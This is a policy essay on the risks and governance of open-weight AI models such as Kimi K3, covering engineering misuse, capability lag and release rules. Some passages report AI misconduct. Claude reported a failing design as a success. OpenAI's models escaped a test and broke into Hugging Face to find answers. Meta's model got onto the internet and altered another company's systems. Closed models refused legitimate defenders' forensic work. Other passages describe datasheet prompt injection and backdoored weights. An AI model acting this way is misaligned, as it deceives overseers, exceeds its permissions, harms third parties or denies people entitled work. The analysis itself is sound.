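For weapons components, the public evidence mostly concerns closed models. Anthropic's misuse report has a chapter on conventional weapons, and the Law Reform Institute showed that models give out sensitive information. People evidently want this help and can get some of it. Neither source shows that anyone built a working part from a model's answers, or how much more a privately run copy of a model would have helped.

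A controlled trial could measure that. Engineers and novices would design a harmless component of similar difficulty, some using a private copy of K3 and others using textbooks and monitored closed models. They would then build and test their designs. No such trial seems to be public.

The evidence that AI speeds up chip design is much better, but it doesn't follow that publication helps rival states make advanced chips. China's government can use Moonshot's models even if Moonshot doesn't publish them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security ministry.

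Publishing weights matters more to states without a leading AI developer, such as Iran, but those states also tend to have the least access to advanced chip factories. K3's release therefore probably added very little to the risk from advanced chips. It may have added somewhat more to the risk from military electronics made with older processes, where a shortage of designers could be the main limit.

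Unsafe designs are the best documented of these harms. The imec researchers found that many of K3's bug fixes were wrong even though they passed the official tests. But in Yoshioka's study the closed model Claude reported a failing converter as a success, so faulty designs are a problem with AI engineering in general. Publishing the weights makes the problem worse because old faults remain in private copies and low prices attract users who can't check the results.

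Sabotage is harder to assess. Someone could publish an altered version of K3 that puts a weakness into every encryption circuit it designs, and a company that downloaded it would have trouble noticing. No such case in chip design appears to be public.

An attacker could also hide instructions in a component's datasheet and wait for an agent to read it. CAISI tested this kind of attack on GLM-5.2 with emails, calendar entries and documents, but not with design files. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded. When a program kept refining the attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as US closed models.

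### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The claim that K3 added little new ability depends on whether closed models were already ahead. Several organisations measure this lead in months by finding when a closed model first reached the open-weight model's level.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. This method gives open-weight models a shorter lag because it allows for uncertainty in the scores. The average rises to six months if the open-weight model's estimated score must be strictly higher than the closed model's.

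*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found shorter lags. When Moonshot published their weights, K3 was 95 days behind and its successor, K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind. The lag grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out, so K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

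CAISI has reported longer lags. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July it found GLM-5.2, released in June, similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

Several measurements cover only hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that leading open-weight models were four months behind the frontier on short tasks and almost seven on long simulated attacks. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, reports Epoch AI's figure for GLM-5.3. The latest result is in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos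 5* (2026), which compares a model whose weights came out in November with a closed model from June.

| Source, 2026 | Ability | Open-weight model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May | General | Best available each day | 4 months |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's April test | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI, July | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
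| Barry, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| AISI, December | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 months |

The research organisation METR measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. In preliminary tests of Chinese models, it found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models performed similarly to frontier models from late 2024. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers abilities relevant to AI research.

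Mozilla used METR's data to calculate a lag of 4.4 months. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months on its figures, so:

2<sup>4.4 ÷ 5.5</sup> ≈ 1.74

The leading closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the leading open models can. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

### Why the real gap may be larger

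Public benchmarks probably understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively for the public tests. A chip company's confidential design work is more like a private test than a public one, so eight to ten months might be a better estimate of the lag in engineering.

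The measurements also compare only models that developers have released or described. Raschka and Epoch AI both point out that the leading companies may have stronger models that they keep private.

K3 came close to the frontier on general benchmarks but was much further behind in hacking, as UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows. On 41 tasks about attacking a web browser's software, the strongest closed models gained full control in 20 on average, while K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest closed models. However, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote after K3's announcement that China had caught up at the frontier, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces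 AI gap with U.S*.

A model can therefore be three months behind on a general index and still lack a particular dangerous skill altogether. A model that trails on the index could also have such a skill, if its developer trained it especially hard in that field.

Index scores from different dates are also hard to compare. Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index when Moonshot announced it in October. By early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. Newer closed models explain part of the wider gap, but the index itself also changes. For example, K3 scored 57 in July, but its improved successor scored only 55 in October.

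### Whether the measurements cover engineering

None of these measurements covers chip design. CAISI tested hacking, software, science and mathematics, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results.

The closest test is Epoch AI's furniture assembly test, in which models answered questions about 60 photographs taken during three IKEA builds. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. Like mechanical design, the task requires working out how parts fit together, but it doesn't involve loads, materials or manufacturing tolerances.

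ChipOmni and Micius-Flash compare open-weight and closed models on circuit design, but they report only scores, which can't show how many months open-weight models lag without tests of older closed models. A government institute could fill this gap cheaply by writing a set of design tasks for the public SKY130 kit, keeping them secret, and running every leading model released since 2025 on them. That would show when a closed model first did what K3 does now. Until then, a lag of three to ten months in engineering is an educated guess based on other fields.

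### How a short lag buys time

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. When a closed model gains a dangerous ability, its developer can restrict it to customers it has checked. A few months later, an open-weight model offers roughly the same ability with no checks. On current measurements, the closed developer's controls delay people determined to misuse the ability by about half a year.

A short lag therefore supports both sides of the argument. Each open release looks less dangerous because closed developers were already selling the ability. But the lag also limits what those developers can achieve with safeguards, because other companies decide how long the safeguards matter. Identity checks that cost a company millions only delay access to the ability, and Moonshot can end that delay by publishing a model's weights.

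Half a year is useful only if someone acts in that time. In computer security, defenders can use it to find and fix weaknesses, but they have to be quick. According to an October report listed by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

In engineering, manufacturing adds to the delay. If an open-weight model is six months behind a closed one and a shared 180-nanometre run takes five months to return chips, about eleven months pass between the closed model's breakthrough and the first chip made with the open-weight model. A government could use that time to tell factories which circuits to look for. Circuit boards take only a few weeks to make, so for most simple electronics nearly all the warning time comes from the lag between the models.

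### Small additions and later improvements

One objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that small additions accumulate, as the International AI Safety Report 2026 notes. If a new release each month raised the chance of some harm by 2%, nobody would think any single one worth stopping. After two years the chance would be 61% higher:

1.02<sup>24</sup> ≈ 1.61

Every release also becomes part of the baseline for the next one. On the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps in June and K3 averaged 17 in July, an increase of six. By November, K3 was part of the baseline for K3.1 Pro. A developer who compares each model only with the previous release can therefore keep reporting modest increases.

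Comparing each model with a fixed date as well, such as January 2025, would show the total increase in risk. But it would also count the effects of progress in closed models and free design tools, which would have happened anyway, as effects of published weights. Using both comparisons seems better than using either alone.

Developers can also argue that if they hold a model back, a rival will soon publish something similar. This is often true. Amazon published Ergo's weights four weeks after Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's, and Ergo scored only slightly lower on Raschka's index. But every developer can make the same argument, so it is only a reason for common rules, not a defence of each release.

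A more technical objection is that tests at release miss what people add later. The imec researchers' agent system greatly improved K3's hardware code without changing the weights, and fine-tuning also greatly improved the model behind Micius-Flash. Smaller details, such as prompts, also affect test results. CAISI found that mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10% when it left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

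AISI says its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it didn't try to maximise their performance. CAISI didn't test versions with the refusals removed. Both sets of results are therefore closer to a minimum than a full account of what someone could do with the weights a year later.

Low prices add to this problem. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost AISI $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost an estimated $0.28, about 1/45 as much. Someone designing a circuit can afford dozens of failed attempts with the cheaper model, as long as they can use a simulator to check which attempt worked.

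A developer can also reduce the risk before publishing. Moonshot announced that it had measured how well K3.1 Pro wrote working exploits and had weakened this ability before releasing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). AISI still found the published model comparable to Claude Mythos 5 on long simulated attacks, so it kept a lot of hacking ability. Skills for military electronics would be even harder to single out and weaken.

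### What people gain from published weights

Published weights let outsiders test a model without the developer's help. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers. But when CAISI and AISI tested K3 a few days before its weights were published, they could run only some tests because of how the model was hosted. AISI says some safety research requires the weights, including part of its own work on what happens inside models.

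This kind of scrutiny is better for finding faults in a model's behaviour than for explaining them. An engineer can run K3 on a thousand circuits and count the errors. Explaining why K3 makes a particular mistake would often require the training data, which Moonshot hasn't published.

A security breach in July is the best example of open weights benefiting defenders. OpenAI's models escaped from an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish weights, to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face wanted AI to help process the evidence, but leading American closed models refused because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. It used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

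Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because hospitals cannot change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both points seem right, since Hugging Face has expert staff who could install a model in an emergency and most hospitals do not.

In chip design, the equivalent of a defender is an engineer who looks for faults or hidden circuits in a design. A closed model might refuse to describe how someone could hide a back door in an encryption chip, even to an engineer whose job is to find one. A company with its own copy of K3 can put that question to the model, and can also use it on files that confidentiality agreements bar the company from sending to cloud models.

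Competition clearly lowers prices. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Mozilla calculates that the lowest price for a model at the level of GPT-4 is about a sixtieth of what it was 45 months earlier. Closed models also contributed to that fall. Published weights give customers some extra protection against price increases because other companies can host the same model. When DeepSeek more than doubled its output prices in August, customers who objected could look for another host.

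Cheaper tokens let design teams make more attempts, run more simulations and have a second agent check the first one's work. This should make designs safer as well as cheaper if companies spend some of the savings on verification.

The savings are smaller for companies that run models themselves. In a survey by Mozilla and SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production. Mozilla attributes this to a lack of good deployment tools. High computing costs were the most common complaint.

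Publication also limits the power of a few companies and their governments. A company that runs K3 on its own servers can't lose access overnight the way Anthropic's customers lost Fable in June, though it may come to depend on a foreign developer for the next version. Publication does much less to spread the ability to train frontier models, because only a few organisations can still afford the computing required.

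These benefits are easier to document than the harms. People are already using the cheaper models, the outside tests and the private copies, whereas most of the evidence of serious engineering misuse is indirect. That favours publishing models at K3's present level. The case is weaker for a future model that could design something no available model can, because the benefits would grow gradually while a single misuse could do great harm.

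### The industry letter of 24 July

In July 2026 the US government was considering action against Chinese developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible, and nearly 200 start-ups asked President Trump not to cut off access to Chinese open-weight models. Two days later, on 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

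The signatories argue that open weights make AI affordable for more organisations, strengthen competition and let customers control their own data. They ask the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, fund shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also want the government to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying.

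They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that many outside researchers will find more faults than one company can. They compare open weights to open-source software, whose users have found and fixed many security holes. The argument is weaker for weights, because nobody can read and correct a single weight in K3 the way a programmer can read and correct a faulty line of code.

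The letter had 25 signatories at first, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral and Mozilla. The number roughly doubled within a day, when OpenAI and Google joined, and reached 77 by 28 July. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as the only frontier developer that declined to sign. OpenAI and Google signed even though they, like Anthropic, depend on selling closed models.

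Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models and described those without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". He agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customer control, and argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop criminals or foreign armies. Anthropic instead wants tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

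The main disagreement is about whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while a vaccine campaign takes years. Engineering is less one-sided because weapon designers and defenders both have to build and test their designs, and both have to wait for factories. Sabotage is closer to the biological case because one hidden fault can spread to millions of chips before anyone finds it.

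On the same day, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a security group with about 35 founding members. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Nvidia agreed on at least that point.

All the participants have money at stake:

| Party | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Led the letter | Sells the accelerators that run published models |
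| Meta and Mistral | Signed | Publish weights themselves |
| Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator | Signed | Invest in start-ups that want cheap models |
| OpenAI and Google | Signed a day later | Sell closed models, publish smaller open-weight ones |
| Anthropic | Didn't sign, opposes a ban | Sells closed models that compete with cheaper open-weight ones |

Anthropic's proposals would also help it commercially. Fewer chips and less distillation would slow its Chinese competitors, and a large company can afford mandatory testing more easily than a small one. Nvidia would lose sales if the government restricted open models or tightened controls on chip exports. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but they are a good reason to give more weight to the measurements by AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI than to either company's predictions.

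The lobbying continued after the threat of a ban had receded. In early December, the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). It said many industries benefit from these models, partly because they lower AI costs. Its members sell business software, so they save money when the models they build into their products get cheaper.

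## Rules on whether weights may be published

Proposed rules on publishing weights differ mainly in who makes the final decision. They range from the lightest, which let the developer decide after following a standard it has chosen to adopt, to the strictest, under which a legislature decides once for every model of a certain kind. The table shows what would probably have happened under each rule in mid-July 2026, when Moonshot AI had announced Kimi K3 but not yet published its weights.

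| Rule | Who decides | Evidence | Probable result for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standard | The developer | Its own risk assessment | Published, perhaps in stages |
| Compulsory testing | The developer, after the tests | Test results, ideally from outsiders | Published with the results, perhaps some weeks later |
| Tiered release | The developer, within limits that a public institute sets | Test results compared with agreed thresholds | Published, unless it crossed a threshold for hacking or biology |
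| Licensing | A government agency | The developer's application | Beijing could refuse; Washington could only restrict American hosts and users |
| Prohibition | A legislature | A fixed limit on ability or size | The same |

### A voluntary standard

Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, developed a release standard with Z.ai. The standard, by Tse and colleagues, adapts an earlier framework that covered AI models in general. That framework relied on identity checks, filters and oversight of users, which a developer can't impose on private copies of a model.

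Both frameworks use red and yellow lines. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards. To estimate how close a release comes to these lines, the developer considers four dimensions. Tse and colleagues don't apply them to engineering, but Moonshot could have used them to assess K3 and military electronics roughly as follows:

| Dimension | What the developer considers | K3 and military electronics |
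|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people will use the model, and who will oversee them | Anywhere, including private servers with no oversight |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | Mainly organisations that can afford servers but lack designers |
| Enabling capability | The most that someone could get out of the weights | Small circuits and chips for older processes |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand the harm and recover | Good for advanced chips, which few factories can make; poor for circuit boards |

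A release crosses a threshold when the first three dimensions together create more risk than society can absorb. There is no formula for this, so the developer has to make an overall judgement. A release can cross the threshold in one country but not in another, and published weights become available in every country at once, so a cautious developer would have to plan for the least prepared country.

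The third dimension is stricter than an ordinary safety test. An open-weight developer has to assess what a well-resourced team could achieve by training the model further, whereas a closed developer can assess its model with refusals, filters and monitoring in place. A less capable model can therefore count as dangerous if its weights are open.

The assessment puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, it releases the model in stages or limits access to certain users, such as vetted researchers. In the red zone, it suspends the release. The amount of testing depends on how the model compares with closed models. A model that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one far below them needs only simple checks. K3 was close to the frontier in general ability and well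 behind in hacking, so it would probably have needed standard tests and landed in the green or yellow zone.

Letting developers judge their own models is a weakness, since Moonshot gains customers and attention by publishing. Companies can also reach very different decisions about similar models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that Anthropic flagged its closed Claude Opus 4 as a possible aid to people making weapons of mass destruction. Meanwhile, DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons knowledge, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but DeepSeek didn't have to show that to anyone.

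An advantage of making this standard voluntary is that Moonshot and Amazon could both adopt it tomorrow without waiting for their governments to agree. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 shows that at least one company will accept a delay. A standard that companies already use is also easier to turn into law. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan expects rules on openness to develop this way, from voluntary efforts to binding ones.

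### Testing what an attacker could make

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained versions of the model for misuse in biology and hacking and compared them with other open-weight and closed models. This is a better test for open weights than asking the unaltered model dangerous questions, because an attacker would remove the model's refusals.

Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on one biology test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that the release could add some biological capability, but published the model. The marginal risk was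 probably small because DeepSeek and Moonshot had already published similar models.

A comparable test of chip design would fine-tune K3 on circuits, connect it to good design tools and let it retry after each failure. The imec researchers' results show that testing only K3's first drafts would greatly underestimate its ability. Tse and colleagues also want developers to retest the affected abilities whenever they materially change a model's training data, architecture or tools.

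The result also depends on who is supposed to be misusing the model. Zhang argues that evaluators should describe this person or group before they start, much as medical researchers publish their analysis plan before a trial. The proposal uses six attributes. The two profiles here are invented examples for a test of military electronics:

| Attribute | Small militia | State design bureau |
|---|---|---|
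| Technical sophistication | Can install published software | Can fine-tune K3 and build agent systems |
| Prior domain knowledge | Hobby electronics | Professional chip design |
| Organisational capacity | Five people | Several specialist teams |
| Operational infrastructure | A workshop and rented servers | Private servers and a test range |
| Financial capacity | $50,000 | Tens of millions of dollars |
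| Time horizon | Six months | Several years |

Such profiles matter even more in engineering than Zhang's examples from biology and hacking suggest, because the results depend so much on how well the user can check designs. A test with experienced designers could show that K3 saves them months of work, while a test with novices might produce only circuits that fail. Both results would be correct but would support different conclusions about whether to publish the weights.

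David Krueger, a machine-learning professor quoted by Zhang, told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced states develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could monitor users after releasing the model, but an open-weight developer with the same doubt has to decide whether to publish the weights without being able to monitor users afterwards.

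Testing open-weight models is useful even though people can remove the safeguards afterwards. OpenAI's method assumes that an attacker will succeed and measures what the model can do without its safeguards, which is what someone deciding whether to publish needs to know. This is a better answer to the common objection that testing is pointless than the one MacCarthy (2026) gives in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat a closed model's safeguards, by distilling or fine-tuning it, and that nobody considers this a reason to exempt closed models from testing. That is true, but removing safeguards from a downloaded model is much easier.

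### The missing threshold for engineering

None of the main frameworks sets a threshold for engineering ability outside weapons of mass destruction, hacking and AI research itself:

| Framework | Abilities or harms with thresholds or special attention |
|---|---|
| Tse and colleagues | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, manipulation, loss of control |
| Most leading companies' safety policies | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking |
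| EU code of practice | The same weapons, hacking, manipulation, loss of control |
| US voluntary review | Hacking |

Some companies also have a threshold for models that speed up AI research. This threshold comes closest to covering K3's engineering work, some of which was on hardware and software for running AI models. But it concerns how quickly AI improves, so a model that was excellent at designing radar circuits could stay below it without anyone measuring that ability.

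There are good reasons for the gap. A bad circuit rarely threatens thousands of lives, and factories and export law can still stop some dangerous designs after the model has produced them. Dangerous engineering skills are also hard to single out, because most have civilian uses.

Export control lists offer a starting point for tests because they already define many sensitive products by performance. For example, a government institute could ask a model to design an analogue-to-digital converter just fast enough to fall under US controls, and see whether the design works in simulation. If it does, the institute could test more closely whether the model helps people who couldn't design such a converter themselves. Success in the first test wouldn't have to block publication, since plenty of engineers can already design one. Until someone runs such tests, a developer could follow every framework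 in the table and still not know what its model adds to weapons engineering.

### The American voluntary review

In the United States, pre-release testing has begun as a voluntary arrangement. President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that lets the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the government can't approve or block a release under this order.

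The White House showed companies the details of its AI vetting plan on 4 August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three people familiar with the policy, that it would cover the top American models and leave out open-weight ones. Xinhua, relaying American reports, added that the plan covered only closed models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, but that open-weight models might face review later if they made a breakthrough.

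The policy may already have changed. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models in its testing framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government finalised the framework that month but had not released it by 10 September. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the choice of models as unknown to the public.

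Under the rules that Dahlkamp and colleagues' sources described, K3 would escape review both because its weights are public and because its developer is Chinese. MacCarthy shows how odd it can be to exempt a model because its weights are public. During a security test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got out onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, which would apparently exempt it from review.

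A threshold based on ability would exempt weak models, whether open or closed, but still cover strong open-weight ones. This weakens the argument that open-weight models need their own exemption because they are less capable and extra work would burden small developers.

Keeping the AI review framework secret makes the burden on small developers worse, because a start-up that plans to publish its first large model can't prepare for tests that OpenAI has read about. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published.

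### European duties for the largest models

The European Union has binding rules. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) notes that many legal frameworks treat open-weight and closed models alike, but that the EU's AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some duties. The exemption doesn't extend to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computational operations. Using the earlier estimate of six operations per active parameter for each token, K3 would reach that level after:

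10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

By 2025, developers had already described training sets more than twice as large, so K3 very probably exceeds the limit. The model probably wouldn't qualify as open source under the Act anyway, because large hosting companies need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the code places more emphasis on safeguards and documentation before release because open-weight models are hard to monitor afterwards.

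Providers don't need approval from European officials to publish a model. They run the tests and decide for themselves. If the Commission later finds a serious problem, it can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but recalling K3 would mainly affect Moonshot's own service. The rules are therefore most useful for getting providers to test before they publish, and Moonshot has a reason to comply if it wants European customers.

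A company that modifies a model enough can become the provider of a new model and take on a provider's duties. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. A chip company that fine-tunes K3 on its old circuit designs would use far less than that.

### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, want to replace the choice between open and closed models with several levels of access. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and testing methods with help from specialists in each field. Their model for involving specialists is the scientific advisory board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which watches for advances that could affect the Chemical Weapons Convention. A similar board for chip design could include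 people from chip factories and export-control agencies.

Developers would then match access to the risk:

- Most models would remain free for anyone to download.
- If a model crossed a threshold but was useful for science, only verified researchers could download it. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already share sensitive records this way.
- Other users could experiment in a sandbox, an isolated environment that lets them work with the model without receiving its weights.
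- Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

K3 would probably have stayed in the first tier, because it was well behind in hacking and no tier has a threshold for chip design. If a later model did need restrictions, verified downloads would suit chip designers much better than sandboxes, because a laboratory with a confidential PDK can't upload it to a developer's sandbox, just as it can't send it to a cloud model.

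Weights released only to verified users can still leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Once one copy leaks, anyone can get the weights without being verified. Developers can mark each copy to help trace a leak, although Tse and colleagues note that people can defeat these marks with some effort.

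A restricted release could still be worthwhile if it gave defenders and testers a few more months, but it would disadvantage people without the right credentials. A start-up in Nairobi might need the weights as much as a university in Oxford does, but would find it harder to prove its trustworthiness. Özcan and colleagues accept that a strict policy could leave most of the world without access to the most capable models.

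### China can stop a release without a licensing law

The Chinese government has more power than any other over whether the weights of K3's successors are published. Webster writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that it can certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, through the law or by other means. It can therefore decide which weights may be published, as a licensing agency would, without publishing criteria or requiring a formal application.

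President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in July that countries must encourage "open source and openness". In the same speech, he called for AI to stay secure and controllable. Webster concludes that the government supports open models and gives equal weight to security, but has not decided how to balance the two.

China's existing rules don't settle whether weights may be published. Özcan and colleagues explain that China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to both open and closed models but focus on content, intellectual property and users' rights. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has since called on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and state which uses are prohibited. Such statements, like licences, do little to stop someone with a private copy from using it in prohibited ways.

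Webster infers that officials didn't consider K3 an unacceptable risk. Publishing it brought Chinese technology to users around the world, helped Moonshot attract investors and staff, and challenged American companies' high prices. Webster doubts the common prediction that Beijing will restrict open models because they could help dissidents, since the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach large numbers of people. A threat to China's own computer systems seems more likely to prompt restrictions.

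Beijing might also prefer to keep a future model's weights unpublished if the model were much better than its rivals at designing chips for the older processes that Chinese factories can run. There is no public sign of such a decision. Beijing could have stopped K3 more easily than any other government, but it had reasons to welcome the release.

### Licensing and free speech

Under a formal licensing law, developers couldn't publish weights without an agency's approval. Some people think the American review is already close to this. Conner's title describes it as a de facto licensing system, and MacCarthy considers it voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses could face export controls.

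Requiring a licence to publish weights in the United States would raise the question of whether weights count as speech. The First Amendment makes it especially hard for the government to impose a prior restraint, a rule that requires official permission before speaking. In the 1990s the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, share an encryption program and a paper about it. As Lawfare recounts, a district court held that both the paper and the source code were speech and that the restriction was unconstitutional. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case. The government loosened the rules before the rehearing, so the case left no binding appeals decision.

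Lawyers disagree about how far this reasoning extends to weights:

- Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a law could restrict the transmission of weights because of what they do, since they generally express nothing. Courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even for source code, which is far more expressive.
- Another Lawfare article argues that language models have a clear claim to count as pure speech because they are models of expressive activity. The government would then have to show that its rule was narrow and served a compelling purpose.
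- Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but still classify restrictions on open release as a form of prior restraint.

The first view seems stronger for the weights themselves, because a person can read Bernstein's program but can't read K3's file to learn what Moonshot thinks. Explanations, training code and circuit diagrams are much closer to ordinary speech, so a law on weights would be easier to defend if it didn't cover them.

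Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. The Supreme Court required such protections for film in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Censors had to decide quickly, go to court if they wanted to prevent a screening, and prove their case there. Applicants also need clear criteria, so that officials can't refuse them for political reasons.

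A licensing law with these protections would need a short deadline for the agency's review. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model, so a 30-day review that started with the announcement would have delayed them by 19 days. The agency would also need to say in advance which abilities justify a refusal. It could refer to existing tests for hacking and biology, but there is no agreed threshold for chip design, so officials would have to rely on their own impressions.

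Licensing also favours large companies, which can afford lawyers and withstand long delays. The agency could reduce this problem by exempting models below a certain level of ability, and most open releases would qualify. In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert suggests learning from car regulation, in which the government sets safety standards and manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet them. Buytaert would allow governments to block a model's release only in rare cases. Self-certification would be quicker than licensing every model, but the agency would have to trust the developers' tests.

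An American licensing requirement wouldn't bind Moonshot, which is based in Beijing. MacCarthy suggests making compliance with safety rules a condition of access to the US market for both foreign and domestic models. This would give Moonshot a commercial reason to comply, though it could still publish the weights and give up its American customers.

### Whether a ban could work

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty (a country's ability to run its own technology without depending on others).

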